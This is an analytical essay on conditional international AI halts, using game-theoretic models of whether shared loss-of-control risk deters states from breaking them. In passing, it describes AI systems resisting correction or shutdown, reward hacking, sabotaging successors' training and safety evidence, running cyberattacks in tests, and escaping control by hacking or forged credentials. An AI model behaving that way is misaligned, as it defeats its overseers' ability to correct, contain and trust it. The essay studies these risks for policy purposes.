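# Shared loss-of-control risk and the incentive to break an AI halt

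## The halt, the temptation to break it, and the reply

A conditional halt is an agreement between states to stop training more capable AI once a stated capability, called the trigger capability, has appeared. A state defects if it continues development, openly or in secret, while the halt is in force. Researchers have proposed such agreements, but no states have signed one.

In *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* (2024), Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would stop any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". Barten built on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal *Science*. These commitments take effect if evaluators find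 certain capabilities in a leading system. Developers could still build narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery. They could also continue with a general system if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control of it was tiny. Barten suggested a limit of 0.002%, which he says is the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors.

Some proposed halts have no such condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation from the day it took effect, whatever the resulting models could do. They want states to stop well before anyone has built the dangerous system, whereas a conditional halt begins only once somebody has built it or something close to it.

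Barten left it to the AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to decide what would trigger the halt. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this postponed the crucial detail. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) supplies some of that detail. It proposes a treaty that would require audits of any model above a computation threshold and let a network of safety institutes pause development if the risks proved unacceptable. Evaluators might test for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, deception, manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, AI development, awareness of being an AI under test, and self-copying.

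Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature. Rewording a prompt can noticeably change a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti's point that although a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A government that wanted to keep training could therefore plausibly deny that any model had reached the trigger.

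### Why a state might defect

Armed forces want several of the things on that list, because a system that can break into foreign networks or plan a long campaign is useful for the same reasons that it is dangerous. A system that can do AI research may be the most tempting, because its owner can use it to develop its successor. So when a test result triggers the halt, every signatory also learns that the advantage is real and near. The state whose laboratory produced the result already has the model, the chips and the staff, so it can defect just by continuing its work while any rivals that comply stop theirs.

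The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, in *Situational Awareness*, a "book-sized manuscript" (Kannegieter 2024, in *Lawfare*) released on 4 June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will dominate whoever does not. He compares this advantage to that of the coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of a hundred hours, and lost 292 of its own people. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive. It might even let the leader find an enemy's submarines and missile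 launchers and disable its nuclear deterrent.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", for a reason that bears directly on a conditional halt. Governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand its military value, so they become willing to sign at about the time when they would gain most from cheating. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overturn the balance with a secret crash programme. Such a programme could overturn the balance in AI if a lead of a few months is decisive.

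In another chapter, *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner writes that reliably controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and that failure could easily be catastrophic if AI begins to improve itself very fast. His remedy is for a coalition of democracies to build a large lead. A two-year lead would let it spend six months on safety, which a two-month lead would not allow. Once its victory was certain, the coalition would offer China and others a share of the benefits in return for accepting its rules. The plan depends on the leader noticing the danger in time and then choosing to slow down, even though its rivals may be stealing its work at that point.

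### Loss of control and misalignment

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its owner's intentions in ways the owner can no longer correct or stop. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* treats it as the extreme case of behaviours such as resisting correction or shut-down. Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended, does not always lead to loss of control. If the owner can still switch a misaligned system off, it is a faulty product. Neither problem arises when an obedient system attacks an enemy on a government's orders, because the weapon is working as intended. Loss of control becomes a risk when a system is both misaligned and capable enough to withstand correction.

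Misalignment can arise even when developers are careful, because they do not write a modern AI system's behaviour directly. An automated training process adjusts billions of numerical weights, and Scher and colleagues explain that nobody can tell from those weights why the system made a given choice or how it would act in unfamiliar conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways training goes wrong. First, developers reward a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended routes to the reward; some current systems knowingly break rules to get it. Second, reward shapes what a system does without determining its goals, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour outside it.

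An AI could harm people without being hostile to them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric project.

A system's controllability in a developer's hands is how likely that developer is to keep it under control. Two governments can disagree about this in good faith, and each may rate its own engineers more highly than its rival's.

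### Two games

Whether a state gains by breaking the halt depends partly on what the other state does, so this is a problem for game theory. Aschenbrenner's picture resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment developed in the 1950s by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells it. The police hold two partners in crime, and each can either stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal.

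In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives a version with weapons. Two states each own ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a state that builds alone takes everything the other has. In the table, the first number in each cell is State A's result and the second is State B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
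| **A defects** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gains nine by defecting. If B defects, A loses one by defecting too and ten by holding back. A does better by defecting either way, and B reasons identically, so both end up one unit worse off than if neither had built anything. An agreement between them needs enforcement because each gains by breaking it, even when sure that the other will keep it.

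Grace then changes the example so that the states are building AI, and if either builds it, there is an even chance that it destroys everything both of them own. A state that builds alone still spends one unit. It then has an even chance of taking ten units from its rival or losing its own ten, so on average it loses one unit.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
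| **A defects** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after a story of two hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. Some papers call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game. A now does better to restrain if B restrains, but still does better to defect if B defects, because in this model the AI may destroy everything anyway, and if it does not, A would rather not be the state without AI. Mutual restraint can therefore last without enforcement as long as each side trusts the other to keep to it, but mutual defection can last too.

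Grace acknowledges that the numbers are made up. If the chance of disaster is low enough, the players are back in the first game, and researchers use formal models to try to find the threshold.

### The reply

The reply to the temptation is that the defector also faces the loss-of-control risk, which offsets what it hopes to gain. This argument has five premises.

1. The trigger capability can escape its owner's control.
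2. The owner would bear the loss.
3. The expected loss exceeds the expected gain.
4. Decision-makers believe this.
5. The state acts on the belief.

The following sections test these premises. The reply can also succeed in part. If the expected loss cancels some of the expected gain from defection, a state has less reason to cheat, though it still has some. The cancelled portion is the offset. Governments can also be wrong about the risk. One that wrongly believed a system was uncontrollable would keep the halt, while one that wrongly trusted its own engineers to control it would break the halt and perhaps ruin itself.

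The idea is older than the proposals for a conditional halt. Katja Grace set it out in the December 2022 essay from which both tables come, and brought it to a wide audience in May 2023 with *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, in *Time*. In an ordinary arms race, she wrote, one party could in theory get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person sees that sprinting might drown everybody, but expects to sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway. The comparison supports the reply but also poses a problem for it, because the sprinter runs despite knowing that the ice is thin.

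Grace was writing about researchers and companies as much as about countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper dated December 2024, Katzke and Futerman (2025) applied the same point to governments and criticized Aschenbrenner by name. They argue that the military advantage that makes superintelligence worth racing for would also make losing control of it ruinous for the state that built it. They take no position on how likely that loss is. They conclude that the United States and China face a stag hunt, so the practical task is to let each check what the other is doing. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, they add that the checks can be imperfect, because the worse the consequences of racing, the more uncertainty a state can tolerate before it abandons restraint. This holds if both governments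 judge the consequences similarly.

Game theorists then studied the question in more detail. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a model that covers both kinds of game. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) added existential and systemic risks that could create conditions for cooperation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues concluded that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest once the perceived cost of losing control is high enough. They hold that governments act on their perception of the cost, whatever the true cost may be.

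Grace made a related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), that people may be racing hard even though racing does not serve them. She pictures cities racing to haul wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether treasure or enemy soldiers are inside. Seeing rival cities do the same gives a city no evidence about what the horses contain.

Some people still argue for racing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, quotes one of them and then disputes the view. This advocate argues that an AI race lacks the safeguard of mutually assured destruction because the loser cannot retaliate by building its own system after the other side has won, and so "there is no pause button".

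Aschenbrenner disagrees with the reply less than he seems to. He accepts that a superintelligence might escape its owner's control and that the result could be catastrophic. But he weighs this against permanent domination by an authoritarian rival, and he thinks a careful leader with enough time can reduce the risk of losing control. He also says that states will race because they fear others will, as well as because they want the prize. The reply addresses the desire for the prize, but in a stag hunt the fear remains, because a state that expects its rival to cheat will cheat first.

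Most of these writers have superintelligence, or something near it, in mind. A conditional halt could be triggered by a much less capable model, such as one that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks and shows no sign of resisting its owner. The defector's rivals would have plenty to fear from such a model, but it is less obvious that the defector would.

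## Which dangerous capabilities also endanger their owner

A state that keeps training past the trigger may build something dangerous to its enemies, to itself or to both, depending on how the harm comes about. In the simplest case, the owner chooses the harm. For example, a government tells its system to find a way into a rival's power grid, the system finds one, and the rival suffers. Being able to inflict such harm is the reason to defect, so it does not support the reply.

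Blowback is harm that a weapon's owner starts and that spreads back to the owner. A contagious pathogen infects people whatever their nationality, and a computer worm may reach the hospitals and banks of the country that released it. Neither case involves an AI disobeying anyone. Blowback gives a state a good reason not to use the weapon but a much weaker reason not to develop it, since a stored pathogen infects nobody unless it leaks. The state can also stockpile a vaccine, or patch its own computers before it releases the worm. It may also want the weapon as a threat, even if it would hesitate to use it.

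Loss of control can happen without anyone deciding to attack. A defector has to train and run a system to benefit from it, and a system that resists correction may start doing so during training or in its first months of internal use. Defecting therefore exposes the defector to the risk. For this reason, only loss of control fully supports the first two premises of the reply, that the trigger capability can escape its owner and that the owner would bear the loss.

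### Sorting the triggers

AI companies have written their own lists of triggers for a halt, though no treaty has fixed one. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy amounted to a conditional halt for one company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI, a research organisation, adds that policies of this type have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A treaty might well adopt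 such thresholds.

The table sorts the main candidates by the harm each could do.

| Candidate trigger | Chosen harm | Blowback | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes, if the agent is contagious | No |
| Breaking into computer networks | Yes | Yes, if the attack spreads by itself | Only as a means of escape |
| Self-copying | A little | Yes, if the owner releases it | Yes |
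| Sabotage by misaligned systems | No | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | No | Yes |

Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Both thresholds concern people misusing a model that does as they ask.

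A great power can already hire people with science degrees, so it has little reason to want a model at the lower threshold and more reason to fear terrorists getting one. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold, not among the current four, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Those models are closer to what a government might want. None of these models would threaten its owner by disobeying. A weapon on the scale of COVID-19 could easily infect the owner's population, but the owner can avoid most of this blowback by leaving the weapon in storage.

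Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is the one that deals only with loss of control. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind AI systems working inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their successors' safety. A state would have good reason to fear such sabotage. But whether a system meets the threshold depends partly on how much access its owner grants, so a defector could try to stay below it by restricting that access, though it would then get less work out of the system. Treaty inspectors would therefore have to check the system's permissions as well as its abilities.

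The threshold for automated research mixes the kinds of danger most thoroughly. It covers systems that could do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, and Anthropic's stated worries include "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For now the company tests only for AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A developer in this position should then, Anthropic recommends, make a strong case on three points:

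- that no users, even ones backed by leading states, become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model;
- that no malicious employee does either;
- that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

The first two points concern harm that someone chooses to cause, and the last concerns loss of control. A government that learned of such a result would learn of a very large potential gain and a danger to itself at about the same time.

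Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met that threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two judgements are compatible, but if a halt began only once someone observed the capability, a government that wanted to continue would cite the judgement about the model, and its rival would cite the filing.

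Anthropic's four thresholds include neither hacking nor self-copying, though Scholefield and colleagues list both among the abilities that treaty evaluators might test. The danger from hacking is mostly harm that someone chooses to do. Hacking also matters for loss of control, because a model that can break into other people's computers may be able to break out of its owner's, but it would have to be misaligned to try. The danger from self-copying is mostly loss of control, because a model that can install itself on outside machines and keep running there is hard to switch off. Armies have limited use for such a model. A state that found this ability in its model would have much to fear and little to gain, so the reply works well here, but few states would be tempted to cheat to get this ability anyway.

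Scher and colleagues avoid having to choose capabilities by limiting computation instead. They would cap training runs at 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They think humanity would probably survive the dangers of AI as an increasingly capable tool, which include economic disruption, unstable deterrence, misuse and mass surveillance. The graver and less reversible danger is AI that stops being a tool and permanently disempowers people. They point out that a government unworried by misalignment might still support a halt because of the other dangers. That may be true when it signs, but it is a poor reason to expect compliance later, because a government that fears AI only as a tool in foreign hands has no selfish reason to give up its own.

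### The code-breaking discoveries

A recent case shows how much a state can value a capability without fearing it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of their unreleased models had exposed mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods now used online. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws do not extend to the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are hurrying to move their own systems to the newer standards and plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

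By then the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. It also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account relayed in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. In a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed people said that Google had paused as well. They also said the agency was considering rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do with AI in this field, and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The NSA had not publicly confirmed any of this. VandeHei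 (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that every company complied.

This was a halt of a sort, requested by a government, but the reported reasons for it have little to do with the reply. VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and crack encryption first. That is a fear of what a rival would do with the capability. The measures the NSA reportedly wanted fit that fear, because they would limit the knowledge to fewer people and bring it closer to the agency.

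The United States is also exposed to the encryption flaws that its laboratories' models found. An NSA notice of 2 December called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The threat comes from other people making or stealing the same discovery, and the owner can remove it by replacing its encryption. It can then still use the weakness against anyone who has not replaced theirs, so the capability keeps much of its value. A state in this position should guard the discovery and upgrade its own systems quickly. It has no reason to wish that its laboratories had stopped sooner, unless it thinks they have also helped its rivals.

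If a conditional halt had named code-breaking as a trigger, the signatory whose laboratory triggered it would have kept its discovery, because stopping training does not erase knowledge. It would also have had an excuse to continue. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It is a sensible reason to look for weaknesses before an enemy finds them, but a government could use nearly the same words to justify breaking the halt.

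However, a model this good at cryptography might use the skill to forge credentials and escape. The owner can deal with that risk by keeping the findings and switching the model off, but doing so is much less attractive when the value lies in the model's continuous work as a researcher or commander.

### When the power to win is also the power to ruin

Katzke and Futerman consider a far stronger system. They grant the assumption, made by Aschenbrenner and other advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption makes loss of control both more likely and more harmful.

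A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power could also overwhelm those of the state that built it. Nuclear weapons need people to launch them, but much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act on its own. If it pursued goals that nobody intended, its owner would be in as much danger as the owner's enemies.

A military advantage is relative, so if AI improved gradually, other states would keep up by developing their own. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a very fast leap, which might occur if AI systems did AI research and each generation sped up the next. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on a vastly more capable one, and developers would have little time to invent others. A race increases the risk of losing control by drawing people and money away from control research.

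The argument about severity mostly holds, but only if the AI itself has the power. An AI that designs better missiles gives its owner an advantage, but people and factories still have to build the missiles and soldiers have to fire them. If that AI stops obeying, the state loses a designer and may have to find sabotaged missiles. If an AI that directs drones and runs network attacks by itself stopped obeying, the state would lose much of its military advantage to the AI. The owner has some protection that its enemies lack, since it controls the AI's buildings and electricity, but the AI already works inside the owner's networks and would not have to break in. Against a full superintelligence, this protection would probably help little, because a system able to outwit a hostile great power could very likely outwit its own guards.

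The argument about likelihood is weaker. It shows at most that loss of control is more likely if AI leaps ahead than if it improves slowly, which would be true even if the probability rose only from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that the probability "is high" does not follow from this comparison.

A conditional halt also undermines Katzke and Futerman's claim that only a sudden leap can give a decisive advantage. They accept that gradual progress could do so if a single state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this unlikely because rivals would see the outcome coming and respond with espionage or force, and because gradual advances spread across borders. Under a halt, however, the rivals that comply have stopped, so a secret defector could pull ahead slowly, testing each generation before training the next, with fewer foreign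 advances to worry about. Katzke and Futerman wrote about an open race, where their point about haste is a good one. A lone cheat has less need to hurry unless it expects inspectors to find it or suspects that others are cheating too.

Fast progress might also help with control, if automated researchers worked on that problem too. But Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, they may also be able to manipulate the evidence, so analysts should consider that much of it may be suspect.

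Katzke and Futerman describe another danger to the owner, which arises even if the system obeys perfectly. The few people who command it could turn it on their own country's institutions, for instance in a coup. A democracy has good reason to fear this, but that fear may do little to restrain defection, because the people who decide whether to defect could be the ones who expect to be in command.

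Both steps of the argument assume a decisive advantage, but a state may cheat for much less. It might want to find submarines more reliably, or to read a rival's messages for two years before the rival changes its encryption. An AI that is good at one of these tasks need not be able to overpower anyone's army, so the argument about severity does not apply to it. A modest advantage is less tempting, but there may be almost no fear of losing control to offset the temptation. The reply is therefore weakest for AI that is useful enough to cheat for but too limited to frighten its owner.

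A defector may not be able to stay in that range. General training tends to improve many abilities at once, so a state that continues only to improve its code-breaking may also get a system that is better at deception and AI research. If its leaders understand this, they have some reason for fear even when the capability they want is harmless to them. They have much less reason for fear if a narrow system can give them what they want.

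### Incidents an owner can survive

A failure of control can be temporary. An AI may act against its owner's intentions for hours or weeks and do expensive damage before it is shut down. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent incidents of this kind when it raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". By then, it was using a more capable model heavily for its own work.

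Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) analyzes reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models separately, and a state weighing defection should do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state values the military advantage at 100 and sees a 25% chance of an incident that would cause a loss of 20. The expected loss is 5, a twentieth of the gain, so the state still has ample reason to defect. If there were instead a 25% chance of losing everything, which the state values at 1,000, the expected loss would be 250, two and a half times the gain. A government warned of a 25% chance of "losing control" therefore learns very little unless it is also told which of these outcomes is meant.

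Recoverable incidents may still affect the decision by changing what a government expects next. If an AI system attacks the government's networks, the government may conclude that a stronger successor could do something worse. After containing several such incidents, it may also conclude that it is good at containing them. That confidence is risky because success against weaker systems is limited evidence that the government could contain one strong enough to prevent its own shutdown.

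## How large the risk must be to cancel the gain

A shared risk of disaster removes a state's incentive to break a halt only if the state's expected loss exceeds its expected gain. That depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, and how much the state would gain if all went well. Researchers have built several small models of this trade-off. Nobody can measure the quantities in these models, so they cannot settle whether a particular state should keep a halt, but they do show which assumptions matter and roughly how much.

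### The break-even risk

The simplest model is in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the forum post of August 2026, which is by Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy. Two states each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. Three quantities describe the rest:

- W is the value of winning, which means building a superintelligence first and keeping control of it.
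- D is the size of the loss, to both states, if the winner loses control.
- p is the probability that the winner loses control.

Papenhausen also assumes that the loser of the race gets −W, a loss as large as the winner's gain, and that if both states build, they are equally likely to win.

Suppose a state is certain that its rival will comply. It gets 0 if it complies too. If it defects, it gets W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so its expected result is (1 − p)W − pD. This equals 0 when

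p = W / (W + D).

The break-even risk is the loss-of-control risk at which a state's expected loss from breaking the halt equals its expected gain. A state does better to defect only if it believes the risk is below that level.

| Size of the loss | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| As bad as victory is good (D = W) | 50% |
| 9 times as bad (D = 9W) | 10% |
| 99 times as bad (D = 99W) | 1% |

Papenhausen was answering Hunter Ash, who advocates racing and had written that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, the threshold is that high only if a state values victory more than avoiding ruin.

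The same model also shows how the reply can partly succeed. Suppose victory is worth 10 and ruin is worth −90, so the break-even risk is 10%. The table gives State A's expected result at one risk below that level and one above it.

| What the states do | A's result at 5% risk | A's result at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0 | 0 |
| Only A defects | 5 | −10 |
| Only B defects | −14 | −26 |
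| Both defect | −4.5 | −18 |

At a 5% risk of ruin, A gains 5 by defecting alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The 95% chance of victory gives an expected gain of 9.5, and the 5% chance of ruin gives an expected loss of 4.5. This loss cancels nearly half the gain, so a treaty would need correspondingly smaller penalties to make cheating unprofitable. At a 20% risk, A loses 10 by defecting alone, and the game is a stag hunt.

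If B defects, however, A does better by defecting too, at either level of risk. As in Grace's stag hunt, B's system might ruin A whatever A does, so the danger doesn't affect A's choice. On these assumptions, if B is sure to build, A will build too, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

The break-even formula does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Papenhausen points this out because that was Ash's main worry. This is correct for a state that trusts its rival completely, since such a state cannot lose by complying. But if the state suspects that its rival may be cheating, the break-even point does depend on how bad losing would be.

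Two of Papenhausen's other assumptions also matter. If losing is less bad than winning is good, perhaps because the victor would be generous, both states prefer an open race to a halt when the risk is very low, and neither has a reason to sign. Papenhausen also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent all later ones, so only the winner's failure endangers anyone. In a comment under the post, Papenhausen notes that if a loser's misaligned system could also cause ruin, restraint could be the better choice even when a rival builds. Joining the race would then make disaster more likely, so the risk would no longer cancel out when a state compares racing with restraint.

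### How bad ruin is compared with victory

The break-even risk falls from 50% to 1% as D rises from W to 99W, so the argument depends mostly on the ratio of D to W. If ruin means human extinction, a very high ratio seems natural. One commenter on Papenhausen's post objected that the gain from victory might be as large as the loss from extinction, or larger, because the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe as it wished. The commenter doubted that real decision-makers think this way, but suggested that an individual leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. Papenhausen replied that most government decision-makers are not considering life extension. That may well be true now, but a leader who came to believe in superintelligence strongly enough to fear it could start to consider both of these gains.

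Another way to estimate the ratio is to ask how much victory would improve the position of a state that already has a good deal to lose. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose research might cause a disaster that ends all their future earnings. They suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If a disaster would likewise destroy everything a state expects from the future, D is the value of that future under the halt. If victory would make that future 10% more valuable, W is a tenth of D and the break-even risk is about 9%. If victory would double its value, W equals D and the break-even risk is 50%.

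This suggests that the reply should work best on a rich and secure state. A government that expects to lose a war or fall from power has less to lose and may hope that AI will rescue it, so it could accept a risk that a secure rival would find absurd.

Fudenberg and Koh also treat development as a series of small steps. If the rival keeps to a halt and its technology stays frozen, a developer should continue as long as the next step raises the value of everything that follows by a larger percentage than the step's chance of causing disaster. If another year of work would add 6% and carries a 4% risk, the developer should go on, but if the risk is 8%, it should stop. A state deciding whether to cheat should therefore consider the extra danger of going further, which could be small just past the trigger even if superintelligence itself would be extremely dangerous. The state might take several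 worthwhile steps before reaching the point where it should stop. Developers in the model know the risk of each step and stop at the right one, but a real state would have to estimate the risk from experience with weaker systems.

Katzke and Futerman derive a stag hunt with less arithmetic. They argue that both states would prefer not to build superintelligence if there is a "non-negligible probability" that building it leads to war, an uncontrolled system or the collapse of the builder's own political order. Their table illustrates this, with the row player's result first, by the usual convention.

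| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's text describes a game in which each side should defect if the other does, but these numbers do not match it. If the column player defects, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is better whatever the other side does, and neither side needs to trust the other. Swapping the two mixed entries, to (0, 2) at the top right and (2, 0) at the bottom left, fixes the problem, so the mismatch is probably a slip.

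The corrected table is a proper stag hunt, but it assumes what the third premise has to establish. A state that defects against a cooperating rival gets 2 instead of 10 because Katzke and Futerman chose those values. By Papenhausen's formula, a non-negligible risk of, say, 1% produces a stag hunt only if ruin is more than 99 times as bad as victory is good. Katzke and Futerman can answer that they also count war and domestic tyranny among the dangers, which raises the total risk. But those dangers can arise from a system that obeys its owner, so they are reasons for restraint separate from the risk of losing control.

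### Careful development against haste

Abraham and colleagues, in their RAND model, assume that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Their model uses four quantities:

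- A is the value to a country of getting AGI first.
- B is the value to the other country, which still benefits when the technology spreads.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline strategy gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates.

When both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first, so two careful countries expect 0.5A + 0.5B each. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Its net gain from accelerating against a careful rival is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If c is smaller than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, in which neither of two careful countries gains by accelerating alone.

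Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows Country 1's expected result for a shared cost below 16 and for one above 16.

| What the countries do | Shared cost c = 10 | Shared cost c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
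| Only Country 1 accelerates | 66 | 51 |
| Only Country 2 accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

Country 1 is tempted to break the halt at a cost of 10, since 66 is more than 60, but not at a cost of 25. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 does 16 points better by accelerating too. This difference is the same in both columns because c again drops out.

The model's expected cost, c, can be converted into the probability needed for the reply by dividing it by the cost of a disaster. If a disaster would cost each country 320, a c of 16 corresponds to a risk of 5%. However, Abraham and colleagues also include in c the misuse of AGI to make weapons and instability between great powers, so a c of 16 might reflect a loss-of-control risk well below 5%.

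They also hold c fixed however large the prize is. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to defeat any army could also ruin its owner, which suggests that c grows with the prize. If c were always a quarter of the difference between A and B, for example, a country would accelerate only if doing so raised its chance of being first by more than 25 percentage points, regardless of the size of that difference. The value of superintelligence would then not be a reason to race by itself, because the danger would grow in proportion to the value.

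Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round has some chance of producing AGI, and if it doesn't, both countries collect a return on their progress so far. If each country commits to one strategy in advance, mutual care is easier to sustain when careful development earns more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In the case above with c = 10, accelerating alone yields a net gain of 6. If the chance of AGI arriving in a round is 10%, mutual care is stable as long as careful development earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50% it must earn 6 more, and at 90% it must earn 54 more. Careful development may not earn more at all, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell.

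The countries may do better if they can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, under which each country stays careful until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. A country tempted to cheat must then weigh a brief advantage against a long period of mutual acceleration. If AGI is far off and both countries prefer mutual care to mutual acceleration, the threat is enough to keep them careful.

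This is a problem for a conditional halt, which begins when the dangerous capability has just appeared. If the final prize may be only a round or two away, a side that cheats has little future cooperation to lose. The threat of ending cooperation also works only if the other side notices the cheating in time. But a halt that stops progress everywhere delays the prize, which gives a cheater more future cooperation to lose, so the halt may become easier to keep once it has lasted for a while.

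### A pause that still has a winner

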